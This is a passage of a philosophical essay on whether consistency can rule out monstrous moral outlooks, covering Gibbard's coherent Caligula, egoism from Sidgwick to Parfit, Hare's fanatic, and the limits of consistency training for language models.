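# Ideally Coherent but Monstrous Moral Outlooks and the Limits of Consistency Training

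## What it means for a moral outlook to be coherent

A moral outlook is the body of judgments by which a person decides what is good, what is right and how to act. A common test of an outlook is whether its judgments fit together. Someone who condemns a lie on Monday and excuses the same lie on Tuesday has made a mistake, and an observer can see this without knowing which judgment is true. The test therefore appeals to people who disagree about morality. It is less clear how much the test can achieve, and philosophers often approach that question through an extreme case.

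The ideally coherent Caligula is an imagined agent, named after the Roman emperor, who values torturing other people for fun. He makes no error of logic or fact, he chooses means that serve his ends, and nothing else he values gives him a reason not to torture. In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), the philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced him into a debate about whether morality follows from consistency. If such an agent is possible, coherence alone cannot rule out a monstrous outlook, and anyone who wants to rule one out has to explain what besides coherence does so.

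### Consistency and coherence

Consistency is the absence of contradiction, either among a set of judgments or between the judgments and their plain implications. For beliefs, the rule is that an agent must not believe both something and its negation (Fullhart and Martinez 2023, *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*).

You violate a related rule, means-end coherence, if you intend an end, believe that you will not reach it unless you now intend a certain means, and do not intend that means. In Fullhart and Martinez's example, you intend to officiate at a friend's wedding and believe that you must first get ordained through the Universal Life Church, but you do not intend to get ordained. You can restore coherence by getting ordained, by giving up the plan to officiate, or by finding out that there is another route. The rule does not favour any of these repairs. Likewise, a Caligula who intends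 to torture, believes he must first buy instruments, and does not intend to buy them can restore coherence either by giving up torture or by buying the instruments.

A coherent outlook is one whose judgments are consistent and support one another, so that each can be explained or predicted from the rest. A man who thinks that theft is wrong, that opera is overrated and that Tuesdays are unlucky is consistent, but none of his opinions supports the others. Neta adds in *Coherence* that one set of attitudes can be more coherent than another even when neither is fully coherent. On Neta's account, a reason to accept one part of an incoherent set is a reason to reject another. For example, if an author defends every claim in a book but admits in the preface that some of them must be false, any support for the preface is evidence against the book's claims taken together.

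Fullhart and Martinez propose a general definition that is closer to consistency than to coherence in this fuller sense. Roughly, a combination of attitudes meets the definition if all of them could be satisfied together in some logically possible world, where a belief is satisfied by being true and an intention by being carried out. Caligula's attitudes easily meet this definition, because it is logically possible for his beliefs about pain to be accurate and his plans to succeed.

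### Formal and substantive constraints

Every constraint so far has been formal, meaning that it governs how judgments relate to one another without specifying which things are good or right. A substantive constraint, such as "suffering is bad", does specify this. Fullhart and Martinez describe a parallel division within rationality. Structural rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, while substantive rationality requires responding correctly to the reasons there are. Caligula has no structural fault by stipulation, and the dispute is over whether he has a substantive one.

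Universalizability is the formal constraint closest to morality. It requires us to judge alike any two cases that differ only in who occupies which role. If Anna may break a promise to Ben, then Ben may break the same promise to Anna, unless the cases differ in more than the names. This requires more than logical consistency, since "Anna may" and "Ben may not" do not contradict each other.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, treat universalizability as one form of a wider demand that moral commitments not vary arbitrarily across equivalent situations. They asked three language models three differently framed questions about each moral scenario, within a single ethical tradition such as utilitarianism, then translated the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario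 and the tradition. The models were small (at most 20 billion parameters). Some of the shifts may have been reasonable, since the framings brought out slightly different moral tensions, but such models are still far from Caligula's perfect coherence.

### Whether a coherent monster makes a mistake

The answer depends on what makes a judgment about reasons true. In this debate, a reason for someone to do something is a consideration that counts in favour of their doing it, whether or not they feel moved by it.

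Realists hold that some truths about what to do don't depend on anyone's attitudes. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) compares these truths, as realists see them, to the fact that the Earth goes round the sun, which stays true whatever anybody thinks or feels about it. On this view, a coherent Caligula is possible, but his moral judgments are false, just as a conspiracy theory can be internally consistent and false.

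Anti-realists hold that truths about reasons depend, at least in part, on attitudes. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) presents their dispute with realists as the old question of whether people value things because they are valuable, or things are valuable because people value them. Humean constructivists, the best known of whom is Sharon Street, give the second answer. They add that an agent's reasons follow from that agent's own values, and that no particular values are shared by all possible agents.

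An agent can still be wrong about her reasons on this view. Hopster imagines Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. Laura already thinks that one should not eat endangered species, so she is wrong about her reasons by her own standards. But the view does not supply a standard outside the agent. Greif retells Street's example of a simple organism that values only its own death. The organism makes no mistake in valuing death, and if it comes upon a poisonous plant, it has a reason to eat the plant.

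Humean constructivists likewise accept that Caligula has reasons to torture. Hopster points out that other people's values may give them excellent reasons to stop him. But they could not truthfully tell him that he had misjudged his own reasons.

Other anti-realists resist that conclusion. Gibbard denies that Caligula has a reason to torture. Kantian constructivists deny that he is coherent. They argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out, that valuing anything commits an agent to valuing humanity, in himself and in others, so a torturer who thought hard enough would find that he contradicts himself. If they are right, a formal constraint can exclude the monster without the help of a substantive one.

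### Training without an answer key

The same issue arises in consistency training, which trains a language model to make its answers agree with one another instead of matching human-written labels. The method appeals to researchers who lack an agreed answer key for ethics, because they can check whether two answers conflict without first deciding which is right.

Moral reasoning has no rule-based checker of the kind that can mark mathematics, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) point out in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a broader reason for training a model on labels it had generated itself. They argue that good human supervision is difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman abilities, in ethics or elsewhere.

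### Four judgments

A small example shows how much a formal constraint can remove. Take two people, A and B, who are alike in every respect that could matter, and ask four questions:

1. May A hurt B for fun?
2. May B hurt A for fun?
3. Should A help B at small cost?
4. Should B help A at small cost?

The four questions have two possible answers each, so there are 16 possible sets of answers. Bare consistency rules out none of them, because no answer to one question by itself contradicts an answer to another.

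Universalizability rules out 12 of the 16 possible sets of answers. Swapping A and B turns question 1 into question 2 and question 3 into question 4, so the first two answers must match, and so must the last two. That leaves two possible answers about hurting and two about helping, which combine into four sets. The table lists all 16 sets and shows whom each of the 12 excluded sets favours.

| | Both should help | Neither need help | Only A should help | Only B should help |
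|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither may hurt** | remains | remains | favours B | favours A |
| **Both may hurt** | remains | remains | favours B | favours A |
| **Only A may hurt** | favours A | favours A | favours A on hurting, B on helping | favours A on both |
| **Only B may hurt** | favours B | favours B | favours B on both | favours B on hurting, A on helping |

Every excluded set favours a named person on at least one of the two matters. Five favour only A, five favour only B, and two favour A on one matter and B on the other. The excluded sets include that of a Caligula who holds that only he may hurt people for fun.

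The outlook "both may hurt, neither need help" still passes the test. It is impartial, since its holder grants that others may hurt him for fun and owe him nothing. Changing every yes to no and every no to yes turns the decent outlook, "neither may hurt, both should help", into this monstrous one. Answers that matched before the change still match after it, so a test that checks only for matching answers must give both outlooks the same result.

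Asking for fuller coherence does not obviously improve matters. Refraining from hurting someone for fun is itself a way of helping that person, and it means giving up only a little amusement. Anyone who accepts this cannot coherently hold the odd set "both may hurt, both should help", which requires helping but allows hurting. The monstrous set remains coherent, because someone who owes others no help at all does not owe them this help either.

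By contrast, adding a substantive constraint such as "it is wrong to cause suffering for fun" rules out both sets that allow hurting.

The example also makes universalizability look stronger than it is, because A and B are alike. Real people differ, and a rule such as "emperors may hurt their subjects" is universal in form because it contains no names. A judge who rejects the rule has to explain why being an emperor is not a relevant difference, and the requirement to treat like cases alike does not provide that explanation.

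### Permitting, favouring and arriving

Three questions are easy to run together here, and evidence that settles one of them may have little bearing on the others.

Humean constructivists and Kantians disagree about whether coherence permits a monstrous outlook. The question concerns only possibility, so one coherent monster would settle it, however unlikely or unstable he might be. In the four-judgment example, coherence does permit a monstrous outlook.

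Coherence comes in degrees, so two moral outlooks may both pass a test of coherence even though one is more coherent than the other. Which one ranks higher can depend on how coherence is measured. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) defines the coherence of a model's answers as their joint likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of answers together. This probability comes from the pretrained prior, which is what the model has learned from text before any further training.

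Suppose that, for questions 1 and 2, the model gives "neither may hurt" a probability of 0.93, "both may hurt" 0.05, and each of the two lopsided pairs 0.01. Under Qiu and colleagues' definition, the decent pair ranks well ahead of "both may hurt", by 0.93 to 0.05.

Neta discusses another measure, due to the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, which divides the joint probability of the answers by the product of their separate probabilities. In the example, each "no" has a probability of 0.94 and each "yes" 0.06. The decent pair then scores 0.93 / (0.94 × 0.94), or about 1.05, and the monstrous pair scores 0.05 / (0.06 × 0.06), or about 13.9. This reverses the order, because two rare answers that usually occur together support each other far more strongly than two answers that were likely anyway.

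Neta rejects measures of this kind, arguing that dividing the same information into different propositions changes the score. Still, the comparison shows that the monstrous pair fits together well, and that its joint likelihood is lower because the model assigned its content a low probability from the start. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about their own subject, arguing that the supervision these methods seem to lack is already in the pretrained prior.

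A training process that searches for coherent answers may not find the most coherent set. Wen and colleagues report that their search often got stuck in a poor starting position when they began with random labels on every example, and that they had more success starting with about eight random labels. So the result depends on the starting point and the search method, as well as on how coherence is scored.

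The result also depends on what the process rewards. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to produce moral arguments that the model itself judged to be good. After training, reversing the order of the two options in an ambiguous dilemma changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. In a separate test, the model was given everyday quarrels as told by each side. It sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Universalizability forbids this kind of partiality, and the training barely reduced it.

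## The consistent egoist, from Sidgwick to Parfit (1874 to 1984)

Long before Gibbard imagined Caligula, moral philosophers worried about a milder figure, the consistent egoist, who takes only his own good as his ultimate end and accepts everything that follows from this. He need not enjoy anyone's suffering, but he will allow any amount of it if preventing it would leave him worse off. His egoism is a claim about what people ought to do, unlike psychological egoism, the claim that people only ever pursue their own welfare.

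### Sidgwick's two egoists

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick asked whether a utilitarian could argue an egoist out of egoism. Sidgwick was himself a utilitarian, and held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He concluded that it depends on how the egoist states his view.

Some egoists claim that their own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, for instance by saying that nature designed them to seek it. A utilitarian can argue from this claim. The point of view of the universe belongs to no particular person, so from it one person's happiness cannot matter more than another's equal happiness. Sidgwick added the axiom that a rational being should aim at good generally and not merely at one part of it, and an egoist who accepts both steps becomes a utilitarian.

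A more careful egoist says only that he ought to seek his own happiness, and makes no claim about the universe. Sidgwick saw no way to argue against him. It is common sense that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us cares about the quality of his own life in a way that he does not care about the lives of others. Sidgwick could not see how to prove that this distinction should make no difference to a person's ultimate end.

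The utilitarian can still point out that decent behaviour benefits the egoist. This may change what a careful egoist does, but not his ultimate end, and it works only where decency does benefit him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the case of a drowning person whom an egoist could save by getting his sleeve wet. If the person can never repay him, and nobody who might reward or punish him is watching, the egoist has no reason to reach in.

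### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick himself found the careful egoist's principle convincing. He thought it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end, but it also seemed to him as certain as an axiom of arithmetic that he ought to promote universal happiness. These convictions conflict whenever doing his duty would leave him less happy overall, and he had no higher principle to rank them, a problem he called the "dualism of practical reason".

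*The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) separates two problems here. The practical problem is that reason cannot settle what we should do when the two principles conflict. The problem about knowledge is that conflicting principles cannot both be self-evident. This is awkward for Sidgwick because, by his own tests for self-evidence, a conflict between two intuitions proves that at least one of them is mistaken.

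A just God who rewarded duty would bring the two principles into line. But Sidgwick had no intuition that such a God exists, and he did not think that wanting one was much evidence. He considered assuming the harmony anyway, because practical reason needs it to be consistent with itself. He suggested that natural science may also rest on assumptions that we accept only because our beliefs would not be coherent without them, but he left that question to general philosophy. Without the assumption of harmony, he expected people to go on doing their duty in ordinary cases, out of sympathy, upbringing and self-interest. In the rarer cases of real conflict, reason would not settle what to do, and people would follow the stronger impulse. Harrison's *The sanctions of utilitarianism* describes the end of the book's first edition as a self-confessed failure.

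The inconsistency was Sidgwick's, however, and not the egoist's. It arises for someone who accepts both principles, and the egoist accepts only one.

### Three egoist principles

People who call egoism inconsistent do not always have the same principle in mind. In *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms*, Ayars and Rosen (2021) distinguish three characters: the solitary shark, the egoist and the egomaniac.

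| Character | Principle | Consistent? | Universalizable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solitary shark** | I ought to seek my good | Yes | Only if he extends it to everyone |
| **Egoist** | Each person ought to seek his own good | Disputed | Yes |
| **Egomaniac** | Everyone ought to seek my good | Yes | Not without a relevant difference between him and others |

The shark has no view about what other people should do, so he has nothing to contradict. Universalizability is still a problem for him because, as Sidgwick put it, whoever judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right for all similar people in similar circumstances. The shark can accept this and become an egoist, or he can stop using the word "ought" and just look after himself, in which case he no longer has a moral view to criticise.

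The egomaniac's principle gives everyone the same goal, so it cannot give two people conflicting goals. But if Ben is just like him, he must grant that everyone ought to seek Ben's good too, and then he has two goals that will often conflict. He can avoid this by claiming that some quality of his, such as his genius, entitles him to be served, but he would then have to serve anyone who turned out to have more of it.

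The egoist passes the test easily, because he allows others exactly what he allows himself. Anyone who wanted to refute him had to find an inconsistency elsewhere in his view.

### Moore's charge and Broad's reply

G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought he had found a contradiction in egoism through the phrase "my own good". He argued that a pleasure can belong to me but its goodness cannot, because a thing can no more be good for one person only than it can exist for one person only. So when I call something my own good, I can only mean that it is good, without qualification, that I should have it. Everyone else then has as much reason as I do to see that I get it. On this reading, egoism implies that each person's happiness is good without qualification, and also that it is the *sole* good. Many different things would then each be the only good thing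 there is, which is a contradiction.

Moore dealt in the same way with Sidgwick's careful egoist, who calls his own happiness the ultimate rational end "for himself". Moore replied that the egoist's happiness is either good in itself, and so part of the universal good, or not good at all, in which case he has no reason to pursue it. In the table's terms, Moore was arguing that anyone who holds the egoist's principle must also hold the egomaniac's, once for each person alive.

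C. D. Broad, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), denied that the egoist has to accept this. An egoist can admit that another person's pleasure is just as good as a similar pleasure of his own, but deny that he has a duty to produce good experiences regardless of who will have them. On the egoist's view there are as many ultimate ends as there are agents, and Broad saw nothing self-contradictory in that. Egoism does contradict Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being should aim at good generally. But Moore had assumed that there must be one state of affairs at which everyone ought to aim, and the egoist rejects that assumption.

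Moore's argument also proves too much, since, as Broad noted, it applies equally to an extreme altruist, who thinks that each person has duties only to others. Most people believe that parents have more urgent duties to their own children than to strangers' children, and this too gives different people different aims. Giving people different aims can therefore hardly be what is wrong with egoism.

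Broad thought egoism was still open to objection. Suppose that one act would raise A's well-being by 5 units and lower B's by 20, while another would raise A's by 4 and lower B's by only 1. The first lowers the total by 15 and the second raises it by 3, yet according to egoism A should do the first. Anyone who finds it self-evident that the right act is the one with the best results can therefore reject egoism. Broad expected people relying on common sense to go further and reject it as grossly immoral. Both are good reasons for most people to reject egoism, but neither shows that the egoist is inconsistent.

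The same disagreement affects Sidgwick's dualism. Moore objected that no God could repair it, because changing the facts cannot remove a contradiction. He was right if egoism and benevolence are rival claims about the sole good. But if they are claims about what to do, as Broad understood egoism, they conflict only when they require different acts. A God who made duty always serve the agent's own interest would then end the practical conflict, although the two principles would still give different reasons for doing our duty.

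### Medlin's argument and Kalin's silent egoist

In 1957 the philosopher Brian Medlin argued that an egoist who urges others to look after their own interests acts against his own, because people who take his advice will get in his way. On Medlin's account, an egoist who believed his principle would try to persuade them of something else. Hauptli (2013) quotes the argument at length in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*.

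That gives the egoist a reason to keep quiet, but Medlin had a deeper argument. He believed that people assert ultimate moral principles to express their own attitudes and produce similar ones in others, not to report facts. So an egoist who tells Tom, Dick and Harry that each should look after himself expresses a wish for Tom to come out on top, and the same wish for Dick and for Harry, each with indifference to everyone else. These wishes cannot all come true, and a listener who adopted them all would not know what to do. Medlin concluded that egoism was inconsistent, though he was careful not to call it contradictory.

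John Hospers answered in 1961 that the egoist can hope that everyone *tries* to win without hoping that everyone wins, like a neutral spectator at a game. This is consistent, but it gives the egoist a liking for contests, which egoism does not require.

Jesse Kalin's *In Defense of Egoism* (1970) dropped the wish altogether. A chess player may see that his opponent ought to move a bishop and put him in check, yet sit quietly and hope that his opponent misses the move. In the same way, an egoist can believe that Tom ought to pursue Tom's interests while hoping that Tom does not.

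Kalin's egoist is consistent, but as a result he is unlikely to recommend his principle to others, blame anyone for breaking it, or justify himself by appeal to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this may disqualify egoism as a *moral* theory, but finds no inconsistency in it. An egoist who doesn't need his theory to count as moral can fall back on rational egoism, which concerns what people have most reason to do and leaves open whether those reasons are moral.

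Medlin's deeper argument still has some force for those who share his form of noncognitivism, on which judging that someone should do something consists at least partly in a desire or a similar attitude. Ayars and Rosen restate the problem with a race between Tom and Harry. The egoist thinks that Tom should win, because that would be best for Tom, and that Harry should win, because that would be best for Harry. If each judgment is a preference, he prefers each outcome to the other.

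In 1996, James Dreier took this to be a problem for noncognitivism, because he thought a theory of what moral judgments are should not rule out a view that looks coherent. His solution was to treat the egoist's attitude as a preference about what sort of person to be. The egoist prefers to be someone who makes himself as happy as he can, and he judges that Tom can be such a person only by winning. An egomaniac called Alan instead prefers that things go well for Alan.

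Ayars and Rosen reply with a case in which Alan has lost his memory. He still thinks that everyone should serve him, but he no longer knows that he is Alan, so Dreier's account misdescribes his attitude. They argue that Dreier's approach also fails to distinguish other views that clearly differ. They conclude that noncognitivism may be false, or that there may be something incoherent, or at least odd, in the usual statements of egoism. Someone who thinks that judgments about reasons are ordinary beliefs can ignore the difficulty.

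### Nagel and the view from outside

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that the egoist has a distorted picture of himself. He began with prudence. If you know that you will need Italian next year, you have a reason to start learning it now, even if you feel no desire to. Someone who saw no reason to prepare would fail to treat the present as one time among others that are equally real. Nagel thought the egoist makes a parallel mistake about people.

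Suppose that I am in pain and judge that I have a reason to stop it. For Nagel, this judgment includes accepting a justification for wanting the pain to stop. Because I am one person among others, I must also be able to make the same judgment from the outside, about a person who happens to be me. On the egoist's principle, this person's pain gives nobody else a reason to want it to stop, so if I set aside which person I am, the judgment no longer justifies wanting anything. The egoist accepts a justification from the inside that he cannot accept from the outside, which Nagel called a form of practical solipsism. Nagel concluded that all genuine reasons must be reasons for anyone to promote the same thing.

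The egoist can reply, following Broad, that he can describe the world from outside without leaving anyone out. On that description, each person, including the one who happens to be me, has a reason to stop his own pain. The egoist accepts that other people are real. He denies only that the outside judgment must give everyone something to want, which is the point in dispute. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, later claimed that reasons are by nature public, which is related to the claim he denies.

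*Egoism and the Structure of Practical Reasoning* (1985), a doctoral dissertation, used Nagel's method against Kalin, arguing that egoistic reasoning lacks objectivity by Kalin's own standards. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel had become less ambitious and accepted that some reasons apply only to the agent whose projects or obligations are at stake, so he no longer treated a reason that one person has and others lack as a sign of solipsism.

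He now based his argument more heavily on pain. On this argument, I have a reason to relieve my pain because of how it feels, not because it is mine. Another person's pain feels just as bad, so I have a reason to relieve that too. I find this harder to resist than the earlier argument.

An egoist may find the same, because the argument starts from something he probably already believes, that his own pain is bad because of how it feels. To reject the argument, he has to say that his pain matters to him only because it is his. He can say this without contradiction, but by this point the argument depends on a claim about what is bad, not just on consistency.

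### Parfit on time and persons

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) attacked egoism, which Parfit called the self-interest theory, from two sides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, an egoist thinks he should give up a small pleasure now for a larger one later, because it makes no difference *when* a good comes to him, but he also thinks it makes all the difference *who* gets the good.

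Suppose Ann can spend some money on a treat worth 3 units of well-being to her today, a pension worth 5 to her in old age, or an operation worth 8 to Ben. At present she wants only the treat. According to utilitarianism, she should pay for the operation, because it does the most good. According to the present-aim theory, people have most reason to satisfy their present desires, so she should buy the treat. According to egoism, she should pay into the pension.

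Ann can ask the egoist why she should give up something she wants today for the sake of an old woman whose desires she does not yet share. His obvious answer is that only the amount of good matters, and 5 is more than 3. But 8 is more than 5, so by that reasoning the money should go to Ben. If he says instead that Ben's good is not *hers*, she can reply that the pension does not satisfy any desire she has *now*. Sidgwick saw this difficulty a century earlier, when he asked why anyone should care more about his own future feelings than about other people's, but he chose not to press it.

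This makes egoism unstable, in the sense that the natural defence of one half of the view undermines the other half. Contradiction would be a worse fault, but the claims that times count equally and that persons do not could both be true. The egoist must either give a reason for treating persons differently from times or accept the difference without one.

Sidgwick's "real and fundamental" distinction between individuals might supply the ground. But utilitarians accept the same facts about separate lives, memories and experiences and draw no egoistic conclusion from them. Parfit also argued that personal identity is not what makes us care specially about our own futures. Suppose surgeons put half of your brain into one body and half into another, and both people wake up with your memories, character and goals. They are two different people, so they cannot both be you, yet it seems reasonable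 to care about each as you would about yourself. The psychological connections must then be what you care about. You may have few of these with yourself in forty years, and some with other people now.

An egoist can answer that an overlapping chain of such connections is enough, even if its two ends have nothing directly in common. Some people care specially about a distant future self they would hardly recognise, and others do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguing from such divided intuitions settles little.

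Parfit's argument comes closer than the others to a charge of incoherence in the fuller sense, because the egoist's judgments fail to support one another. But Ann can remove the tension either by starting to care about Ben or by no longer caring about her own old age, and the second would make her view more uniform without making it kinder.

### What survives

The egoist whose position survives believes that each person ought to do what best serves his own good. He does not want others to act on this view, and he does not accept any ranking of outcomes that everyone must share. Each attempt to refute this position relied on a further premise. Moore assumed that whatever is good gives everyone a reason to pursue it. Medlin assumed that judging that someone ought to do something includes wanting him to do it. Nagel's early argument assumed that a judgment about a person's reasons keeps its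 force when made from outside that person's point of view. Parfit's challenge assumed that treating times differently from persons needs a justification.

Even if the egoist accepted Moore's premise, his resulting outlook would not have to be decent. A requirement that everyone share the same ultimate aims is stricter than universalizability, but it is still formal, because it does not specify the aims. Someone who thinks that everybody ought to cause as much suffering as possible, including his own, meets it. The argument from how pain feels does exclude him, because it starts from the claim that pain is bad.

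Moore soon stopped claiming a proof. The chapter *Intrinsic Value* of his *Ethics* (1912) considers a person who has thought clearly about the matter and concludes that he need never sacrifice his own good to the general good. Moore thought it self-evident that such a person was mistaken, but impossible to prove.

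## Hare's fanatic and later forms of coherent extremism (1963 to the 2020s)

The consistent egoist could reject each premise that his critics added. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare looked for premises that nobody who makes moral judgments could reject, and thought he had found them in the meaning of the word "ought". His theory, universal prescriptivism, works more easily against most selfish people than against someone who is not selfish at all.

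### The debtor

Hare places two formal constraints on a moral "ought". It is prescriptive, which means that saying someone ought to do something commits you to the imperative "let him do it" and to wanting this more than anything that conflicts with it. It is also universalizable, so it applies to every similar case.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare applied them to a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B is thinking of imprisoning A.

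1. If B says only "I will put A in prison", he has made no moral judgment, and there may be nothing to say to him.
2. If he says "I ought to put A in prison", he commits himself to a principle, such as that creditors should imprison debtors who will not otherwise pay.
3. The principle covers B's own debt, so it implies that C should imprison B.
4. Because "ought" is prescriptive, B must be willing to say "let C put me in prison".
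5. B does not want to go to prison, so he cannot sincerely say this, and he has to withdraw his judgment about A.

The argument relies on B's own wish to stay out of prison, not on anyone telling him that imprisoning debtors is cruel. It works even without C, because B's principle also implies "let me be put in prison if I am ever in A's situation", and B is unlikely to want that either.

This test is more demanding than the matching test in the four-judgment example, which the outlook "both may hurt, neither need help" passed, because Hare also asks whether someone who permits others to hurt him can want them to hurt him. The emperor whose rule was "emperors may hurt their subjects" faces the same question, since he has to accept being hurt in any situation where he is the subject.

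### The Nazi who includes himself

Two kinds of people escape the argument: those who make no moral judgments and fanatics. Hare always allowed that anyone could decline to make moral judgments, like the egoist who gives up the word "ought". Philosophy Now's *RM Hare 1919 2002* gives the standard example of a fanatic, a sincere Nazi who prescribes killing all Jews and accepts that others should kill him too if he turned out to be Jewish. He has universalized his principle and considered his own place under it. The argument fails at the fifth step because that step relies on a selfish wish, and his wish to live is weaker than his devotion to the cause.

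In *Toleration and Fanaticism* (Hare 1963), Hare explained the escape by distinguishing interests from ideals. The debtor argument works by setting a person's interests in one role against his interests in another. An ideal is a view about what people or societies should be like, regardless of whose interests it serves, and a fanatic pursues his ideal at the expense of everyone's interests, including his own. Hare had a liberal argue against a fanatical fascist to show both the scope and the limits of moral reasoning. He conceded that this kind of argument would not work on a fascist who really would accept the victim's place, though he thought such people were rare.

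*Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) asks whether Hare must say that the fanatic makes no error. On the 1963 theory it is hard to see what the error could be. The Nazi's logic is sound, he may have his facts right, and Hare did not believe in moral facts that the Nazi could get wrong. Unlike the egomaniac, the Nazi also treats himself exactly as he treats others.

### Weighing preferences

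Hare later tried to close this gap, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Rabinowicz analyzes his argument step by step in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009).

Suppose you want to move a stranger's bicycle to park your car, and he would rather you left it alone. If you judge that you ought to move it, your judgment also applies to the hypothetical case in which you are the cyclist. There you have his body, character and desires, so you cannot say that you personally wouldn't mind.

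Hare then claimed that if you fully know how strongly the cyclist objects, you will come to object equally strongly to having it done to you in his place. Gibbard later named this principle Conditional Reflection. You now have two conflicting preferences of your own, and Hare thought you should follow the stronger one, as you would if the bicycle were yours. When an action affects many people, you take on all their preferences in this way and add them up. The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's combined preferences, weighted by strength.

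Here an ideal is just one more preference, and it counts only for as much as people want it. Suppose that the Nazi's wish to kill a Jewish man has strength 50, and the man's aversion to being killed has strength 100. Once the Nazi has fully imagined being his victim, he too has an aversion of strength 100, and he must give way. Under Hare's 1963 account, the Nazi could reply that his ideal mattered more to him than his interests. Hare's new answer was that letting an ideal override stronger preferences, just because it is your own, is a kind of egoism.

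The verdict now depends on the numbers.

| In favour of killing | Against | Balance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fanatic at 50 | One victim at 100 | −50 | Wrong |
| One fanatic at 150 | One victim at 100 | +50 | Right |
| Three fanatics at 50 each | One victim at 100 | +50 | Right |
| One fanatic at 150 | Two victims at 100 each | −50 | Wrong |

The second row is worse for Hare than his original concession. In 1963 he had no argument against the fanatic, but he did not have to agree with him. Here his own method commits him to agreeing that the killing ought to happen, and a victim who reasoned as Hare recommends would have to agree too. In the third row, several ordinary fanatics are enough, and none has to be unusually intense.

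Hare answered that a preference as strong as 150 is possible but improbable. He thought a typical fanatic has failed to give due weight to his own interests, including those he would have in his victim's place. He also adopted Richard Brandt's idea that the preferences that matter to a rational agent are those that would survive full exposure to logic and the facts. A hatred based on racial myths might not survive this. Hare also held that people should follow simple principles in daily life, such as a ban on murder, because they calculate badly and deceive themselves. These replies may well be right about actual Nazis, but they rely on facts about human psychology and do not refute a fanatic whose preference is strong enough and well informed enough.

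A more direct reply would be to exclude the fanatic's wish because it concerns someone else's life and not his own experience. This would leave almost nothing to weigh against the victim's 100. However, Hare was inclined to count every preference, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that his framework could justify leaving some out. A rule that counts a man's wish to live but not his neighbour's wish to see him dead is a good one, but it looks like a substantive constraint and does not come from the meaning of "ought".

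### From knowing a preference to sharing it

Much of the criticism concerns Conditional Reflection. Rabinowicz gives the example of someone who knows he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, but who does not now want to cause pain in that situation because he regards the sadist's desire as corrupt. Rabinowicz suggests that the principle needs some qualification, and that it may be a requirement of rationality rather than a conceptual truth. But the Nazi can also use any exception for corrupt desires. He can say that he does not endorse a Jew's wish to survive, even for the case in which he is the Jew. To rule this out, Hare would need a view about which desires really are corrupt.

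Hare defended the principle by claiming that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that thinking of someone as "I", even hypothetically, already means taking that person's side. The philosopher Zeno Vendler objected that Hare should separate this claim about how the word works from the much stranger claim that there is a bare self which could have been anyone. Hare replied that "I might be Napoleon" is true, and that a world in which he was Napoleon would differ from this one, though not in any of its general features. He was willing to consider being a stove, but thought this pointless, since he could not care what happened to him if he were one.

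Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo, is also a problem for the argument. If thinking of him as "I" meant siding with him completely, nobody could consistently prescribe his defeat. So Hare needed the weaker claim that we must give Napoleon's wish exactly as much weight as anyone else's equally strong wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear how the logic of "ought" and "I" could prove that we must give people's wishes exactly this much weight.

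G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found a different gap, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. Even if the Nazi comes to share his victim's aversion to being killed, his new aversion is to being killed in a hypothetical case. Killing the man in the actual case satisfies the Nazi's original wish and does not frustrate the new one, so the two do not conflict.

Universalizability partly fills the gap, because it requires one prescription for both cases. If the Nazi extends "kill" to the case in which he is the victim, an aversion of 100 outweighs his wish of 50. With more victims, though, this repair gives the wrong answer by Hare's own standard. If a fanatic's wish to kill has a strength of 110 and two victims each have an aversion of 100, the total against killing is 200, so preference utilitarianism forbids it. But the fanatic can be only one victim at a time, so he compares 110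 with 100 in each hypothetical case, and his wish to kill is stronger both times.

Persson suggested that the fanatic should pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. His expected result from the killing is then (110 − 100 − 100) / 3, or −30, so he must refuse. But the fanatic does know which person he is, and consistency does not require him to ignore it. Persson himself saw that his suggestion suited Hare badly, since Hare wanted rational people to use all the information they have. Hare did not want moral reasoning to depend on a pretence, and in 1989 he proposed another solution, which Rabinowicz finds quite unsatisfactory.

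### Fanaticism about small probabilities

In recent decision theory, a fanatic is instead someone who prefers a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a large one. Such a person may hate no one and want only to help.

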